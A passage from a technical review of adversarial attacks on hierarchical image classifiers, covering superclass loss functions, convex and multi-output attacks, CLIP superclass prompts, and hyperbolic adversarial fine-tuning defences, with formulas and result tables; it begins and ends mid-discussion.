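The attack increases the loss, so it raises the logit of any label in the superclass whose probability is above $1/n$. In a superclass of five cats, for example, "Persian cat" might have a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.02 each. The gradient is then 3.5 for the Persian and −0.9 for each of the other cats, so the attack makes the network more certain of the correct answer. The loss still goes up because $-\ln p_i$ grows without limit as the probability of any one cat approaches zero.

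Kumano and colleagues explain the failure as a conflict between the terms, since each lowers one label's score and raises all the others. On the undefended CIFAR-100 network, 100 steps of this attack reduced superclass accuracy only from 87.5% to 77.2%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell further, from 81.7% to 50.3%. Many ImageNet superclasses have only one label, and with $n = 1$ the loss is ordinary cross-entropy.

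A variant adds up the logits in each superclass, then applies softmax to the totals. The logits of similar labels tend to be positive together, so the total for the true superclass is large and its probability quickly gets close to 1. The gradient then almost vanishes. This attack left the undefended CIFAR-100 network with 38.7% accuracy, compared with 26.5% after a flat attack.

### Why the maximum oscillates

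Minimizing the maximum logit in the superclass targets only the leading label at each step. Suppose "Persian cat" has a logit of 6 and "Siamese cat" has 5.9. A step that lowers the Persian logit to 5.5 may raise the Siamese logit to 6.2, because the gradient contains no information about the Siamese logit. The next step lowers the Siamese logit and may raise the Persian one again. Minimizing the log-sum-exp instead would give the two logits almost equal weight from the start, which favors changes that lower both.

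The next table shows the remaining superclass accuracy on the adversarially trained networks.

| Loss | CIFAR-100, 1 step | CIFAR-100, 100 steps | ImageNet, 1 step | ImageNet, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 51.8% | 28.2% | 47.1% | 24.5% |
| Log-sum-exp | 51.2% | 27.8% | 47.1% | 24.6% |
| Weighted sum | 55.4% | 26.3% | 48.1% | 21.7% |
| Cross-entropy of summed logits | 62.4% | 49.6% | 58.7% | 47.8% |
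| Summed cross-entropy | 73.2% | 72.1% | 53.1% | 37.2% |

Oscillation can't explain much of why the maximum does worse over many steps, though Kumano and colleagues give it as one reason. The log-sum-exp takes every label into account at each step, yet after 100 steps it was only 0.4 points better than the maximum on CIFAR-100 and 0.1 points worse on ImageNet. The weighted sum was better than the maximum by 1.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.8 on ImageNet. Kumano and colleagues leave the question of which property of a loss matters most to future work.

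A similar weighting had mixed effects in targeted runs. With a single target, it left 23.2% on ImageNet, compared with 27.5% for cross-entropy, but 30.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 28.2% for cross-entropy. So a loss that works well in one kind of attack may do poorly in another.

### Repeated runs against a single run

The following table compares the best results of each kind. The repeated runs use the smallest number of sorted targets that beat the single run.

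| Network | No attack | Flat attack | Sorted targets | Single run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, undefended | 87.5% | 26.5% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarially trained | 76.5% | 43.1% | 26.1% (4 minutes) | 26.3% (1 minute) |
| ImageNet, undefended | 81.7% | 12.2% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 64.2% | 26.1% | 21.5% (5 minutes) | 21.7% (2 minutes) |

On the undefended networks, one sorted target was enough to move every picture. On the trained networks, the sorted attack used three targets and so had three random starts, while the single run had one. A difference of 0.2 points is about 20 pictures in CIFAR-100 and 10 in the ImageNet sample. Repeating the single run with new noise might close that gap and would still take less time on CIFAR-100.

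Kumano and colleagues advise against making the full list of targets the standard test, because few research groups would have the computing resources for it. They recommend the single run or a small number of targets, which is sensible for comparing many networks or generating pictures during training. The full list is worth the computing time to support a claim that a particular network is safe. On ImageNet, it took just over a day and found successful perturbations for roughly another 1% of pictures.

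### Attacks on deeper trees

In a hierarchy with more than two levels, an attacker can also control how far the wrong answer is from the right one. In *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbeláez measure this distance by the height of the lowest node that contains both labels, as Bertinetto and colleagues do. They call it the hierarchical distance $d_H(y, j)$. In iNaturalist-H, the distance is 1 for two species in the same genus, 3 for species in the same order but different families, and 7 for species from different kingdoms. The average mistake is the mean distance between the predicted and true labels over all misclassified pictures.

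Their three attacks all use PGD with a cross-entropy loss, but they change which classes compete with the true one. Two of them keep the species labels and restrict the set $C$ in the denominator:

$$\ell(x, y) = -\ln \frac{\exp(l_y)}{\sum_{j \in C} \exp(l_j)}$$

In the Lower Hierarchical Attack (LHA), $C$ contains the labels within distance $h$ of the true label. In the Greater Hierarchical Attack (GHA), it contains the true label and all labels at distance $h$ or more. When $h = 1$, $C$ contains every label, so GHA is the same as ordinary PGD.

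The Node-based Hierarchical Attack (NHA) treats the nodes at height $h$ as the classes. Each node $v$ gets the highest logit among the labels below it, $L_v = \max_{i \in v} l_i$, and if $v_y$ is the node above the true label, the loss is

$$\ell(x, y) = -\ln \frac{\exp(L_{v_y})}{\sum_v \exp(L_v)}$$

Jeanneret and colleagues derive the maximum as a fast approximation to the log-sum-exp, which would give the node's total probability. Under the top-label rule, the maximum is the more accurate choice, because the node with the largest $L_v$ is always the one that contains the top label, while the node with the largest total probability may not contain it.

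The table shows some of the results from the paper's *Supplemental Material* for an adversarially trained network under 50-step attacks with a budget of 4/255. The number after @ is the height $h$. The last column is this report's own estimate, explained below the table.

| Attack | Label accuracy | Average mistake, all errors | Average mistake, errors caused by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.40% | 3.21 | |
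| PGD | 12.33% | 3.20 | 3.2 |
| LHA@1 | 14.64% | 2.98 | 2.0 |
| LHA@5 | 12.23% | 3.15 | 2.9 |
| GHA@3 | 15.07% | 3.33 | 3.8 |
| GHA@6 | 18.42% | 3.33 | 4.0 |
| NHA@1 | 15.12% | 3.38 | 4.1 |
| NHA@3 | 16.39% | 3.41 | 4.3 |
| NHA@6 | 23.12% | 3.36 | 4.6 |

The reported average mistake makes the attacks look more alike than they are because it includes errors the network made without being attacked. The network mislabelled 68.60% of the pictures before any attack, and the attacks altered only the pictures it had labelled correctly. Under PGD, the earlier errors make up more than three quarters of the errors in the average. The last column subtracts them, and there NHA@3 causes errors about one level further up the tree than PGD does. When Jeanneret and colleagues compared only the successful attacks, NHA's errors were between 0.86 and 1.67 levels more severe than PGD's.

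More severe attacks succeeded less often. Label accuracy dropped by 19 points under PGD, 15 under NHA@3 and 8 under NHA@6. NHA@6 is meant to make the classifier assign an image to a different kingdom, and there are only three kingdoms.

GHA is less severe than NHA because its loss does not suppress the labels close to the true one. With $h = 6$, the loss compares a beetle species only with species from other phyla and kingdoms, so another beetle can still rank first after the attack has lowered the true label's score. The average error caused by GHA@6 was at distance 4.0, so many pictures must have received labels closer to the true one than the attacker intended. NHA avoids this by treating every label under the true node as correct.

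These accuracies are for species labels, so they don't show how many pictures left a given superclass. A version of NHA@3 built on AutoAttack gives a slightly better indication. It attacks every picture that the network places in the correct taxonomic order, even if the species is wrong. With the same budget, its average mistake was 4.32, compared with 3.41 for the PGD version, although label accuracy was about the same at 16.65%. Much of that difference probably comes from attacking more pictures rather than from a stronger search.

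LHA@5 unexpectedly lowered accuracy slightly more than PGD did, despite using fewer classes. The difference was only 0.1 points, but it also appeared at budgets of 6/255 and 8/255. Jeanneret and colleagues suspect that the gradients of very distant classes are of little use and interfere with the attack.

### A loss for a chosen superclass

All of these losses push a picture out of its own superclass. Fixed-budget attacks towards a chosen superclass date from 2018, when *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) examined whether adversarial pictures can mislead people. The paper merged some of the ImageNet labels into six coarse classes, including "dog", "cat" and "snake". It used gradient steps to minimise $-\ln P(c \mid x)$ across ten networks, where $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability of the chosen coarse class. The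 budget was large, at 32/255 or 40/255.

Some of the pictures showed cats and were altered to be classified as dogs. Others showed something unrelated, such as an airplane, and were altered towards the same class. The pictures fooled two networks that had not been used to make them. They also influenced the answers of people who saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds and had to choose between two classes.

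If $P(c \mid x)$ is the sum of the probabilities of the labels in $c$, this loss suits a classifier that uses the summing rule. Under the top-label rule it can fail, because the total may rise without any label in $c$ becoming the top label. Suppose "Persian cat" has a logit of 2, and "sedan", "minivan" and "taxi" have logits of 0.5 each. Within the budget, the attacker can either raise all three vehicle logits by 1.2 or raise only the "sedan" logit by 1.8.

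| Change | Highest vehicle logit | Total vehicle probability | Top label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise all three vehicles by 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.69 | Persian cat |
| Raise only the sedan by 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.64 | Sedan |

The loss based on total probability prefers the first change, which leaves the picture a cat. A high enough total does guarantee success. If $c$ has $n$ labels and a total probability of $P_c$, its best label has at least $P_c/n$, and no outside label can have more than $1 - P_c$. One of the labels in $c$ must therefore win once

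$$P_c > \frac{n}{n+1}$$

This threshold is 75% for three labels and 83% for five. For a superclass of 130 dog breeds it is above 99%, so a rising total is a poor indicator of how close the attack is to success.

A better loss for the top-label rule, derived here from the losses above, treats the two groups of labels differently. Only one label in $c$ has to rise, so it uses the maximum there. Every label outside $c$ has to stay below that one, so it uses the log-sum-exp for the rest:

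$$J_c(x) = \max_{j \in S_c} l_j(x) - \ln \sum_{i \notin S_c} \exp\big(l_i(x)\big)$$

The attacker increases $J_c$ with PGD. In the example, $J_c$ is −0.3 for the first change and 0.3 for the second, so maximizing this loss favors the second change, which works. A positive $J_c$ always means success, because the log-sum-exp is never smaller than the highest outside logit. The attack can also succeed while $J_c$ is negative if several outside labels have similar scores, so the attacker should check the top label after each step.

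Swapping the two operations would lose this guarantee. The log-sum-exp of the logits for the $n$ labels in $c$ can exceed the highest of them by up to $\ln n$, or about 1.6 for five labels, so the superclass could appear to contain the highest-scoring label when it doesn't. For a tree with several levels, the attacker can instead minimise the loss of the node-based attack with the chosen node in place of the true one.

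The maximum in $J_c$ follows the label $j$ in $c$ with the largest current $l_j$, which may not be the easiest label to reach. When $c$ is small, the attacker can run a separate attack on each label, replacing the maximum with $l_j$. For a large superclass, one run of $J_c$ followed by runs on a few sorted targets would be a reasonable compromise. A weighted version may also be worth trying, since the weighted sum was the strongest of Kumano and colleagues' losses over 100 steps.

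### Outputs that are not one score per label

These losses are designed for networks that give each label its own score and pick the label with the highest score. Such networks usually learn from one-hot targets, which are 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Some networks instead give each label a codeword, a pattern of +1s and −1s, and pick the label whose codeword best matches their outputs. Others decide separately whether each label applies, so a picture can have several labels. In both cases, the attacker has to change many outputs at once.

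Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *JMA*, present an attack for all these designs. It looks for the smallest perturbation instead of using a fixed budget, but an attacker can compare the size of the result with the budget afterwards. Let $J$ be the matrix whose rows are the input gradients of the outputs, and let $d$ be a desired change in those outputs. Under a linear estimate, the smallest perturbation that produces $d$ is

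$$\delta = J^\top (J J^\top)^{-1} d, \qquad \|\delta\|_2^2 = d^\top (J J^\top)^{-1} d$$

The second expression is a squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures $d$ by how much the pixels must change. When two outputs have similar gradients, raising both takes a smaller perturbation than moving them in opposite directions. The nearest successful point in output space can therefore need a larger perturbation than one further away.

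The attack then looks for the cheapest $d$ that makes the target win. If $c_t$ is the target's codeword, $c_i$ a rival's and $f$ the current output, the condition for each rival is

$$(f + d)^\top c_t \ge (f + d)^\top c_i$$

Tondi and colleagues turn this into a least-squares problem with one non-negative unknown per rival, for which fast solvers exist. If the resulting picture doesn't reach the target, the attack takes a small step in that direction, recomputes the gradients and repeats the process. Once it succeeds, a binary search between the new picture and the previous one reduces the perturbation.

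For an ordinary classifier, the conditions require only that the target's score be at least as high as every other score. In that case, JMA solves nearly the same problem as the convex program for a single target label, but updates the gradients as it runs. The attacker can adapt JMA to a chosen superclass in the same way.

A classifier with 20 yes-or-no outputs has about a million possible combinations of answers, and comparing the target with all of them would be slow. Because every combination is allowed, the attack needs only 20 conditions, each requiring one output to be on the correct side of its threshold.

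JMA's advantage is greatest when the attack has to change many outputs. Tondi and colleagues attacked 200 pictures per test. On a traffic-sign classifier that uses codewords, JMA reached the target for 98% of pictures, averaging 9.4 seconds and about 29 iterations each. An attack designed for codewords succeeded on 93% but took more than 1,000 iterations, and Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on only about 30%. On an ordinary traffic-sign classifier, JMA was faster and succeeded more often than Carlini and Wagner's attack, but its perturbations were larger.

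On a network that detects 20 kinds of object, JMA produced exactly the desired set of labels for 95% of images when five labels had to change, and for almost 90% when ten had to change. When all 20 had to change, JMA succeeded on 26% of images, while a multi-label version of Carlini and Wagner's attack never succeeded.

A hierarchical classifier with a yes-or-no output for every node would pose a similar problem. To change its prediction from Persian cat to sedan, the attacker has to change four outputs, switching off "Persian cat" and "cat" and switching on "sedan" and "vehicle". The 95% success rate for five changes suggests that this is feasible. However, those tests used random combinations of objects, and outputs that are consistent with the hierarchy might be easier or harder to produce.

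### Recent attacks on groups of labels

Some newer work defines success by groups of labels but doesn't limit the change to each pixel. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) generates adversarial images from text prompts that name a broad WordNet class and a specific label within it. The attack succeeds only if the classifier predicts a label outside the broad class, so if that class is "dog", mistaking one kind of dog for another doesn't count. The test uses only broad classes with more than three ImageNet labels.

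Other recent attacks keep the pixel budget but target models that score superclasses directly, as Heidarizadeh and colleagues do with coarse-to-fine classifiers. Dong and colleagues attack CLIP models, which can compare a picture with the texts for both "equine" and "horse". When they altered pictures to make the model get the superclass wrong, it often got the label wrong too, and did so more often as the budget grew. A bottom-up classifier that gets the superclass wrong always gets the label wrong too, but CLIP scores the two texts separately, so it could in principle reject "equine" and still answer "horse".

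Dong and colleagues make training images by attacking every level of the tree at once. They sum the levels' cross-entropy losses, weighting level $l$ by $1 - l/(L+1)$, where the labels are level 0 and $L$ is the top level. With $L = 3$, the weights are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so the specific label still has the most influence on the perturbation.

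## Attacks on classifiers that score the superclass directly

When a classifier scores each superclass directly, a targeted superclass attack is an ordinary targeted attack on a short list of classes. An attack aimed at "vehicle" succeeds once "vehicle" scores higher than every other superclass, so the attacker doesn't have to look for the easiest vehicle label. Top-down classifiers score superclasses in a separate stage. Vision-language models such as CLIP also score them directly when they compare a picture with the words for each superclass.

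### The conditions at each stage

Let $C_i(x)$ be the score that the first stage of a top-down classifier gives superclass $i$, and let $F^i_j(x)$ be the score that the second stage gives label $j$ within that superclass. The altered picture enters the chosen superclass $c$ when

$$C_c(x+\delta) > C_i(x+\delta)\quad\text{for every } i \ne c$$

The attack's conditions don't involve the label scores, so the attacker can ignore the second stage. For CIFAR-100, the attacker has to solve one problem with 19 conditions, compared with five problems with 95 conditions each for a bottom-up classifier.

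An attacker who also wants a particular label $t$ inside $c$ has to add the conditions

$$F^c_t(x+\delta) > F^c_j(x+\delta)\quad\text{for every } j \in S_c,\; j \ne t$$

In CIFAR-100 that adds four, for a total of 23. Labels in other superclasses are irrelevant, because the classifier never compares them with $t$.

These extra conditions involve a branch that the classifier wouldn't use on the original picture. If the picture shows a cat, for example, the classifier doesn't run the network that tells vehicles apart. A white-box attacker can run that network anyway, and it will return a score for every vehicle label even though its training included no cats. The scores may be fairly arbitrary, so "truck" could start with a much higher score than "sedan".

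Heidarizadeh and colleagues also define a reverse attack, which changes the label and keeps the superclass. If $a$ is the true superclass and $y$ the original label, it requires

$$C_a(x+\delta) > C_i(x+\delta)\quad\text{for every } i \ne a$$

$$\max_{j \in S_a,\; j \ne y} F^a_j(x+\delta) > F^a_y(x+\delta)$$

An error that keeps the superclass can still be harmful. If all speed-limit signs form one superclass, changing the predicted limit from 30 km/h to 120 km/h is a reverse attack, and a safety test that checks only superclasses would not detect it.

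A perturbation that changes the label either keeps the superclass or changes it. The cost of changing the label is therefore the smaller of the other two costs:

$$d_{\text{change}} = \min(d_{\text{reverse}},\; d_{\text{leave}})$$

A small example shows how the two stages combine. The picture again has two pixel values that start at 0, and the classifier has two superclasses with two labels each.

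| Stage | Class | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Superclass | Cat | $0$ |
| Superclass | Vehicle | $x_2 - 2$ |
| Label within "cat" | Persian | $0$ |
| Label within "cat" | Siamese | $x_1 - 1$ |
| Label within "vehicle" | Truck | $0$ |
| Label within "vehicle" | Sedan | $x_1 - 1.5$ |

Raising $x_2$ to 2 moves the image to the boundary of "vehicle", and the second stage outputs "truck" just past that boundary. To get "sedan", the attacker also has to raise $x_1$ to 1.5, which brings the $\ell_2$ size of the perturbation to 2.5. The reverse attack needs only $x_1 = 1$.

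Choosing the label increases the change required from 2 to 2.5 because the two stages respond to different pixels. The increase might be zero if the change that made the picture a vehicle also favoured "sedan", and would be more than 0.5 if it favoured "truck".

### Convex attacks on coarse-to-fine classifiers

*Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (Atia and Alkhouri, 2021) formulated convex programs for attacking top-down classifiers and solved them with ADMM. It evaluated the perturbations by how much accuracy the classifier lost and how visible the changes were, and compared them with perturbations made for ordinary one-stage classifiers.

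Linear estimates of the scores turn the conditions above into such a program. To enter $c$ under the label $t$, the attacker looks for the smallest $\delta$ that satisfies

$$\delta^\top\big(\nabla_x C_c - \nabla_x C_i\big) \ge C_i(x) - C_c(x) + \kappa \quad\text{for every } i \ne c$$

$$\delta^\top\big(\nabla_x F^c_t - \nabla_x F^c_j\big) \ge F^c_j(x) - F^c_t(x) + \kappa \quad\text{for every } j \in S_c,\; j \ne t$$

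As before, $\kappa$ is a safety margin. An attacker who doesn't care about the label drops the second line. Either way, the attacker solves only one program, because they have already chosen the winner at each stage.

Leaving the true superclass is simpler still. The picture leaves $a$ as soon as any other superclass overtakes it, so each candidate $c$ has a single condition. Without the margin and the limits on pixel values, the estimated cost is

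$$\min_{c \ne a}\; \frac{C_a(x) - C_c(x)}{\|\nabla_x C_a(x) - \nabla_x C_c(x)\|_2}$$

MALT ranks labels by this ratio of gap to gradient difference. In the bottom-up example, ranking by the ratio led to the wrong vehicle because there was a second cat label. At the superclass stage "cat" has only one score, so that problem doesn't arise.

For the reverse attack, the attacker solves one program for each other label in $S_a$ and adds conditions that hold the superclass in place:

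$$\delta^\top\big(\nabla_x C_a - \nabla_x C_i\big) \ge C_i(x) - C_a(x) + \kappa \quad\text{for every } i \ne a$$

If the original picture is well inside its superclass, the right-hand side is negative, so a small perturbation satisfies these conditions automatically. The conditions matter only for pictures near the edge of the superclass.

The weak point is the linear estimate of the second stage. The attacker computes the vehicle branch's gradients at a picture of a cat, but uses them to estimate the branch's output at a picture that the first stage classifies as a vehicle. Recomputing the gradients as the picture changes would help more here than in an attack on the superclass alone.

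### Nested two-way splits

A tree can also consist entirely of yes-or-no decisions, a design called a nested dichotomy. The first classifier might separate animals from objects, the next might separate vehicles from other objects, and so on down to a single label. Heidarizadeh and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Alkhouri, Velasquez and Atia that extends the attacks to this design.

Let $h_n(x)$ be the score at split $n$, where a positive score sends the picture left and a negative one sends it right. For a superclass that corresponds to one node of the tree, let $\sigma_n$ be $+1$ if the path to that node goes left at split $n$ and $-1$ if it goes right. The picture enters the superclass when

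$$\sigma_n\, h_n(x+\delta) > 0 \quad\text{for every split } n \text{ on the path}$$

The number of conditions equals the depth of the node. In a balanced binary tree with eight superclasses, the attacker must satisfy three conditions, one at each split, compared with seven for a single superclass stage with eight scores.

An attacker can move an image out of its superclass by reversing any one split on its path through the tree. The smallest perturbation that does this is the distance to the nearest boundary among those splits, so one weak classifier near the top of the tree makes every superclass below it vulnerable. Moving an image into a chosen superclass is harder because every split on the new path has to go the right way at once. If the first split already does, as when the attacker wants to turn a cat into a dog, the attack only has to leave it unchanged.

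These formulas assume that the system commits to a branch at every split, so they don't apply to systems that use the multiplication rule.

### Building superclass scores from label scores

An attacker can also compute superclass scores for a bottom-up classifier, even though the classifier doesn't use them. In *A Non-Targeted Attack Approach for the Coarse Misclassification Problem*, Alkhouri, Velasquez and Atia add up the label probabilities in each superclass and attack the totals. In their example, six labels have probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0, 0.6 and 0. Grouping them in pairs gives superclass scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

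The attack starts with a small budget and a random perturbation within it. It takes one gradient step that raises the loss for the true superclass, then checks whether the top label is now outside that superclass. If not, it increases the budget and tries again. With $L$ budgets to try, this takes $L$ searches, whereas running a targeted attack on every label outside the superclass would take $95L$ for CIFAR-100.

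The total avoids the conflict that made the summed cross-entropy fail. If $q_a$ is the total probability of the true superclass, the loss is $-\ln q_a$, and its gradient with respect to the logit $l_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial(-\ln q_a)}{\partial l_j} = \begin{cases} -\,p_j\,(1-q_a)/q_a & \text{if } j \in S_a \\ p_j & \text{if } j \notin S_a \end{cases}$$

Raising the loss pushes down the scores of all labels in the true superclass and pushes up the scores of all others. The gradient shrinks as $q_a$ approaches 1, but the one-step method uses only the gradient's signs, so this does not weaken the attack unless the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

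In their experiments, this method took less time and found smaller perturbations than trying every outside label. It was faster because it ran fewer searches. Its perturbations could be smaller only because the searches over outside labels were imperfect, since a perfect search over all of them would always find the smallest perturbation.

The loss uses the total probability of each superclass, while the stopping test uses the superclass of the top label. The attack may therefore continue with a larger budget after the true superclass no longer has the highest total probability.

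### Why top-down classifiers may be easier to fool

Experiments with convex attacks on both designs found that bottom-up classifiers were more robust than top-down ones. The decision rule can't be the whole explanation. Suppose the superclass score of a top-down classifier is simply the highest label score that a bottom-up classifier gives in that superclass:

$$C_c(x) = \max_{j \in S_c} g_j(x)$$

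The two classifiers then choose the same superclass for every picture, so a superclass attack needs an equally large perturbation against both. Any difference in superclass robustness has to come from what the networks learn.

One likely cause is the training signal. A network that only has to separate animals from vehicles can rely on a few shared cues, such as fur, and an attacker can concentrate on those. It would need more detailed features if it also had to tell a Persian from a Siamese. This is consistent with Valmadre's explanation for why ordinary networks are more accurate on unaltered pictures, which is that a broad class may be easier to learn as a union of specific ones.

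When an attack lowers the score of one label, a similar label can also replace it as the top prediction, as "Siamese" did for "Persian" in the five-label example. A network trained on superclasses could learn the same behaviour, but its training doesn't require it to keep a separate score for each kind of cat.

If the comparison also counts label errors, the top-down design has another disadvantage. The attacker can make the final label wrong by fooling the network at either stage, and can choose the weaker one for each picture.

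The superclass stage of a top-down classifier gives the attacker fewer wrong answers to aim at than a bottom-up classifier does. On CIFAR-100, it has 19 wrong superclasses, while a bottom-up classifier has 95 labels outside the true superclass. The nearest wrong answer is often closer when there are more of them, so a top-down classifier could be safer on some datasets.

The choice of attack may also affect the comparison, because convex attacks depend on linear estimates. If those estimates fit one design better, that design will look weaker than it is. A stronger comparison would train both designs on the same pictures with networks of the same size, then attack both with many steps of PGD, recomputing the gradients at each step. It would also have to account for accuracy on unaltered pictures, because a less accurate classifier starts with more pictures close to a boundary.

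### Steering relevance heatmaps

The attack by Heidarizadeh and colleagues on top-down classifiers doesn't aim at the scores themselves. It works on relevance heatmaps, which give each pixel a share of the responsibility for a class's score. Layer-wise relevance propagation computes a heatmap by starting at the score and working backwards through the network. In its basic form, each neuron $k$ divides its relevance $R_k$ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

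$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{m} a_{m} w_{mk}}\, R_k$$

Here $a_j$ is the output of neuron $j$ and $w_{jk}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $k$. If a neuron with a relevance of 3 received contributions of 4 and 2 from two inputs, those inputs get relevances of 2 and 1. The process continues until it reaches the pixels.

The attacker then alters the picture to replace the heatmaps' evidence for the current superclass with evidence for another. This attack requires more access than those described so far. Scores and input gradients are not enough, because calculating the heatmaps uses the weights and outputs of every layer.

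Heidarizadeh and colleagues tested the attack on VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, with 393 ImageNet labels in eight superclasses. Versions of the attack fooled the superclass stage on 87.1% to 99.3% of pictures. DeepFool, which they adapted to the two-stage classifier, succeeded on 100% with much smaller changes to the pictures.

The heatmap method is therefore clearly worse at finding small perturbations. Its purpose is to show which parts of a picture the attack exploits at each stage. That is useful for studying a network, but an analyst could also run DeepFool and compare the heatmaps before and after the attack. Steering the heatmaps would be easier to justify if the resulting perturbations revealed something that this comparison missed.

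DeepFool's perturbations were about 2.25 times as large for changing the superclass as for changing the label within it. Their size relative to the size of the picture was 0.0045 at the superclass stage and 0.0020 at the label stage.

Several things contribute to that ratio. The eight superclasses average about 49 of the 393 labels each, so DeepFool has about 48 wrong answers to choose from at the label stage and only seven at the superclass stage. Images from the same superclass also tend to look more alike than images from different ones. And the two stages learn different tasks, so the ratio doesn't isolate the effect of grouping labels in a single network.

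The attacker in the heatmap method doesn't choose the new superclass freely. The algorithm picks the one that scores second on the original picture:

$$c^* = \arg\max_{i \ne a} C_i(x)$$

For an image of a cat, the runner-up superclass $c^*$ might be "dog", even if the attacker would prefer "vehicle". The attack is therefore untargeted. Replacing $c^*$ with a superclass chosen in advance would make it targeted, but would probably lower the success rates, since the runner-up is usually one of the easiest superclasses to reach.

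### Superclasses written as text

CLIP can score an image against any class described in text. Its image encoder turns the image into a vector, and its text encoder does the same for a phrase such as "This is a photo of a horse". The class's score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors. Anyone can add a superclass by writing "This is a photo of an equine", without retraining the model.

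Let $u(x)$ be the picture's vector and $w_i$ the vector for superclass prompt $i$, all scaled to length 1. The picture enters superclass $c$ when

$$u(x+\delta)^\top (w_c - w_i) > 0 \quad\text{for every } i \ne c$$

The text vectors stay fixed during the attack, so these conditions are linear in the image vector. The image encoder makes the attack difficult because it determines how far that vector moves when the pixels change. The attacker can run PGD on a cross-entropy loss over the superclass prompts, exactly as in a flat targeted attack.

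Prompt wording affects the attacker as well as the user. Each additional prompt adds a condition the attack must satisfy, and replacing "equine" with "horse or zebra" moves the decision boundary even though the superclass contains the same animals. A perturbation that works for one set of prompts may therefore fail for another.

The superclass prompt can also disagree with the top label. Suppose CLIP gives a photograph of a horse these similarities:

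| Prompt | Superclass | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | Equine | 0.29 |
| Zebra | Equine | 0.22 |
| Taxi | Car | 0.26 |
| Freight car | Car | 0.21 |
| "Equine" as a superclass prompt | | 0.22 |
| "Car" as a superclass prompt | | 0.25 |

The top label is "horse", so looking up its superclass gives "equine", but comparing the two superclass prompts gives "car". The similarity for "equine" need not equal the highest, the average or any other combination of the similarities for "horse" and "zebra". People also rarely caption a photograph of a horse with the word "equine", so the text vector for "equine" may match such pictures poorly.

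An attacker therefore needs to know how the system determines the superclass. If it uses the prompts, the attacker can succeed while "horse" remains the top label. If it looks up the superclass of the top label, changing the answer to "equine" may achieve nothing. An attacker who wants both methods to return "vehicle" has to satisfy both sets of conditions, and the smallest perturbation that does so is at least as large as the larger of the two minimum perturbations needed to satisfy each set separately.

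### How far superclass attacks carry over to labels

Dong and colleagues tested how attacks at one level affect the other. They started from CLIP models that earlier researchers had fine-tuned on attacked pictures. One fine-tuning method, TeCoA, trains the model to match attacked pictures to the text of their correct label. PMG-FT adds a penalty on the model's internal features, and FARE trains the image encoder without labels.

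All three are weak against superclass attacks. The next table gives figures at both levels for TeCoA and two versions of Dong and colleagues' training. The Euclidean version adds superclass classification in ordinary space, and the hyperbolic version is their main defence. All accuracies under attack were measured with AutoAttack.

| Accuracy | TeCoA | Euclidean | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, unaltered pictures | 52.62% | 53.24% | 62.14% |
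| Labels, attack on labels | 37.62% | 38.16% | 42.72% |
| Labels, attack on superclasses | 46.58% | 48.09% | 63.34% |
| Superclasses, unaltered pictures | 61.80% | 68.31% | 71.68% |
| Superclasses, attack on superclasses | 47.20% | 55.38% | 57.13% |
| Superclasses, attack on labels | 55.27% | 63.94% | 66.40% |

Attacks on TeCoA transfer between labels and superclasses, but they lose more than half of their effect. Superclass attacks reduced label accuracy by 6 points, compared with 15 for direct attacks on labels. Label attacks reduced superclass accuracy by 6.5 points, compared with 14.6 for direct attacks on superclasses.

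The same figures suggest that the two kinds of prompt often give conflicting predictions under attack. Superclass attacks lower TeCoA's superclass accuracy by 14.6 points but its label accuracy by only 6 points on the same pictures. Some of the pictures already had wrong labels before the attack, so the difference between these drops isn't the exact number of conflicting predictions.

In the hyperbolic column, label accuracy rose from 62.14% on unaltered pictures to 63.34% on pictures altered to fool the superclass. A perturbation can correct a label by accident, but a net gain is surprising from an attack that lowers superclass accuracy by 14.6 points. Label accuracy also rose under one of two alternative numerical settings, so a single misprint is an unlikely explanation. Until someone reproduces it, the result is weak evidence that the defence stops transfer completely.

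### Training against attacks at every level

Dong and colleagues' defence fine-tunes CLIP to place labels and superclasses at different positions in the same Poincaré ball, a model of hyperbolic geometry in which distances grow rapidly towards the edge. With the curvature they use, a point at radius $\rho$ is $2\,\mathrm{artanh}(\rho)$ from the centre, which is about 1.1 at a radius of 0.5, 2.9 at 0.9 and 5.3 at 0.99. The extra room near the edge suits a tree, which has more branches further from its root.

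Training places general concepts closer to the centre and specific ones closer to the edge. The text vector for a superclass such as "canine" comes from CLIP's text encoder, but no photograph shows a canine in general. The method therefore averages the vectors of the wolf pictures in a training batch to represent "wolf", then averages "wolf" and "dog" to represent "canine". In hyperbolic space, this kind of average lies nearer the centre than the points averaged, as the vector for a superclass should.

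At each level, the model compares these averages with the text vectors. If $\phi^l_c$ is the image average for class $c$ at level $l$ and $\psi^l_i$ is the text vector for class $i$, the probability of the correct class is

$$p^l_c = \frac{\exp\big(-d(\phi^l_c, \psi^l_c)\big)}{\eta^l_c + \sum_i \exp\big(-d(\phi^l_c, \psi^l_i)\big)}$$

where $d$ is hyperbolic distance. The term $\eta^l_c$ adds wrong answers from the levels just above and below, leaving out the class's own parent and children. Further penalties keep each superclass nearer the centre than its labels and keep individual pictures close to the text of their label without letting them collapse onto it.

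The training attack alters the pictures and also makes small changes to the text vectors. Training with an attack on every level of the tree together gave 42.72% label accuracy under AutoAttack and took only about 4% longer than training on label attacks alone, which gave 40.23%. Making separate pictures for each level gave 40.88% but took more than twice as long.

Dong and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet with up to five levels of superclasses, using three-step attacks with a budget of 1/255. The table gives label accuracy with the same budget, averaged over ImageNet and 14 datasets not used for fine-tuning. AoS is a 2025 defence by some of the same researchers.

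| Model | Unaltered | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
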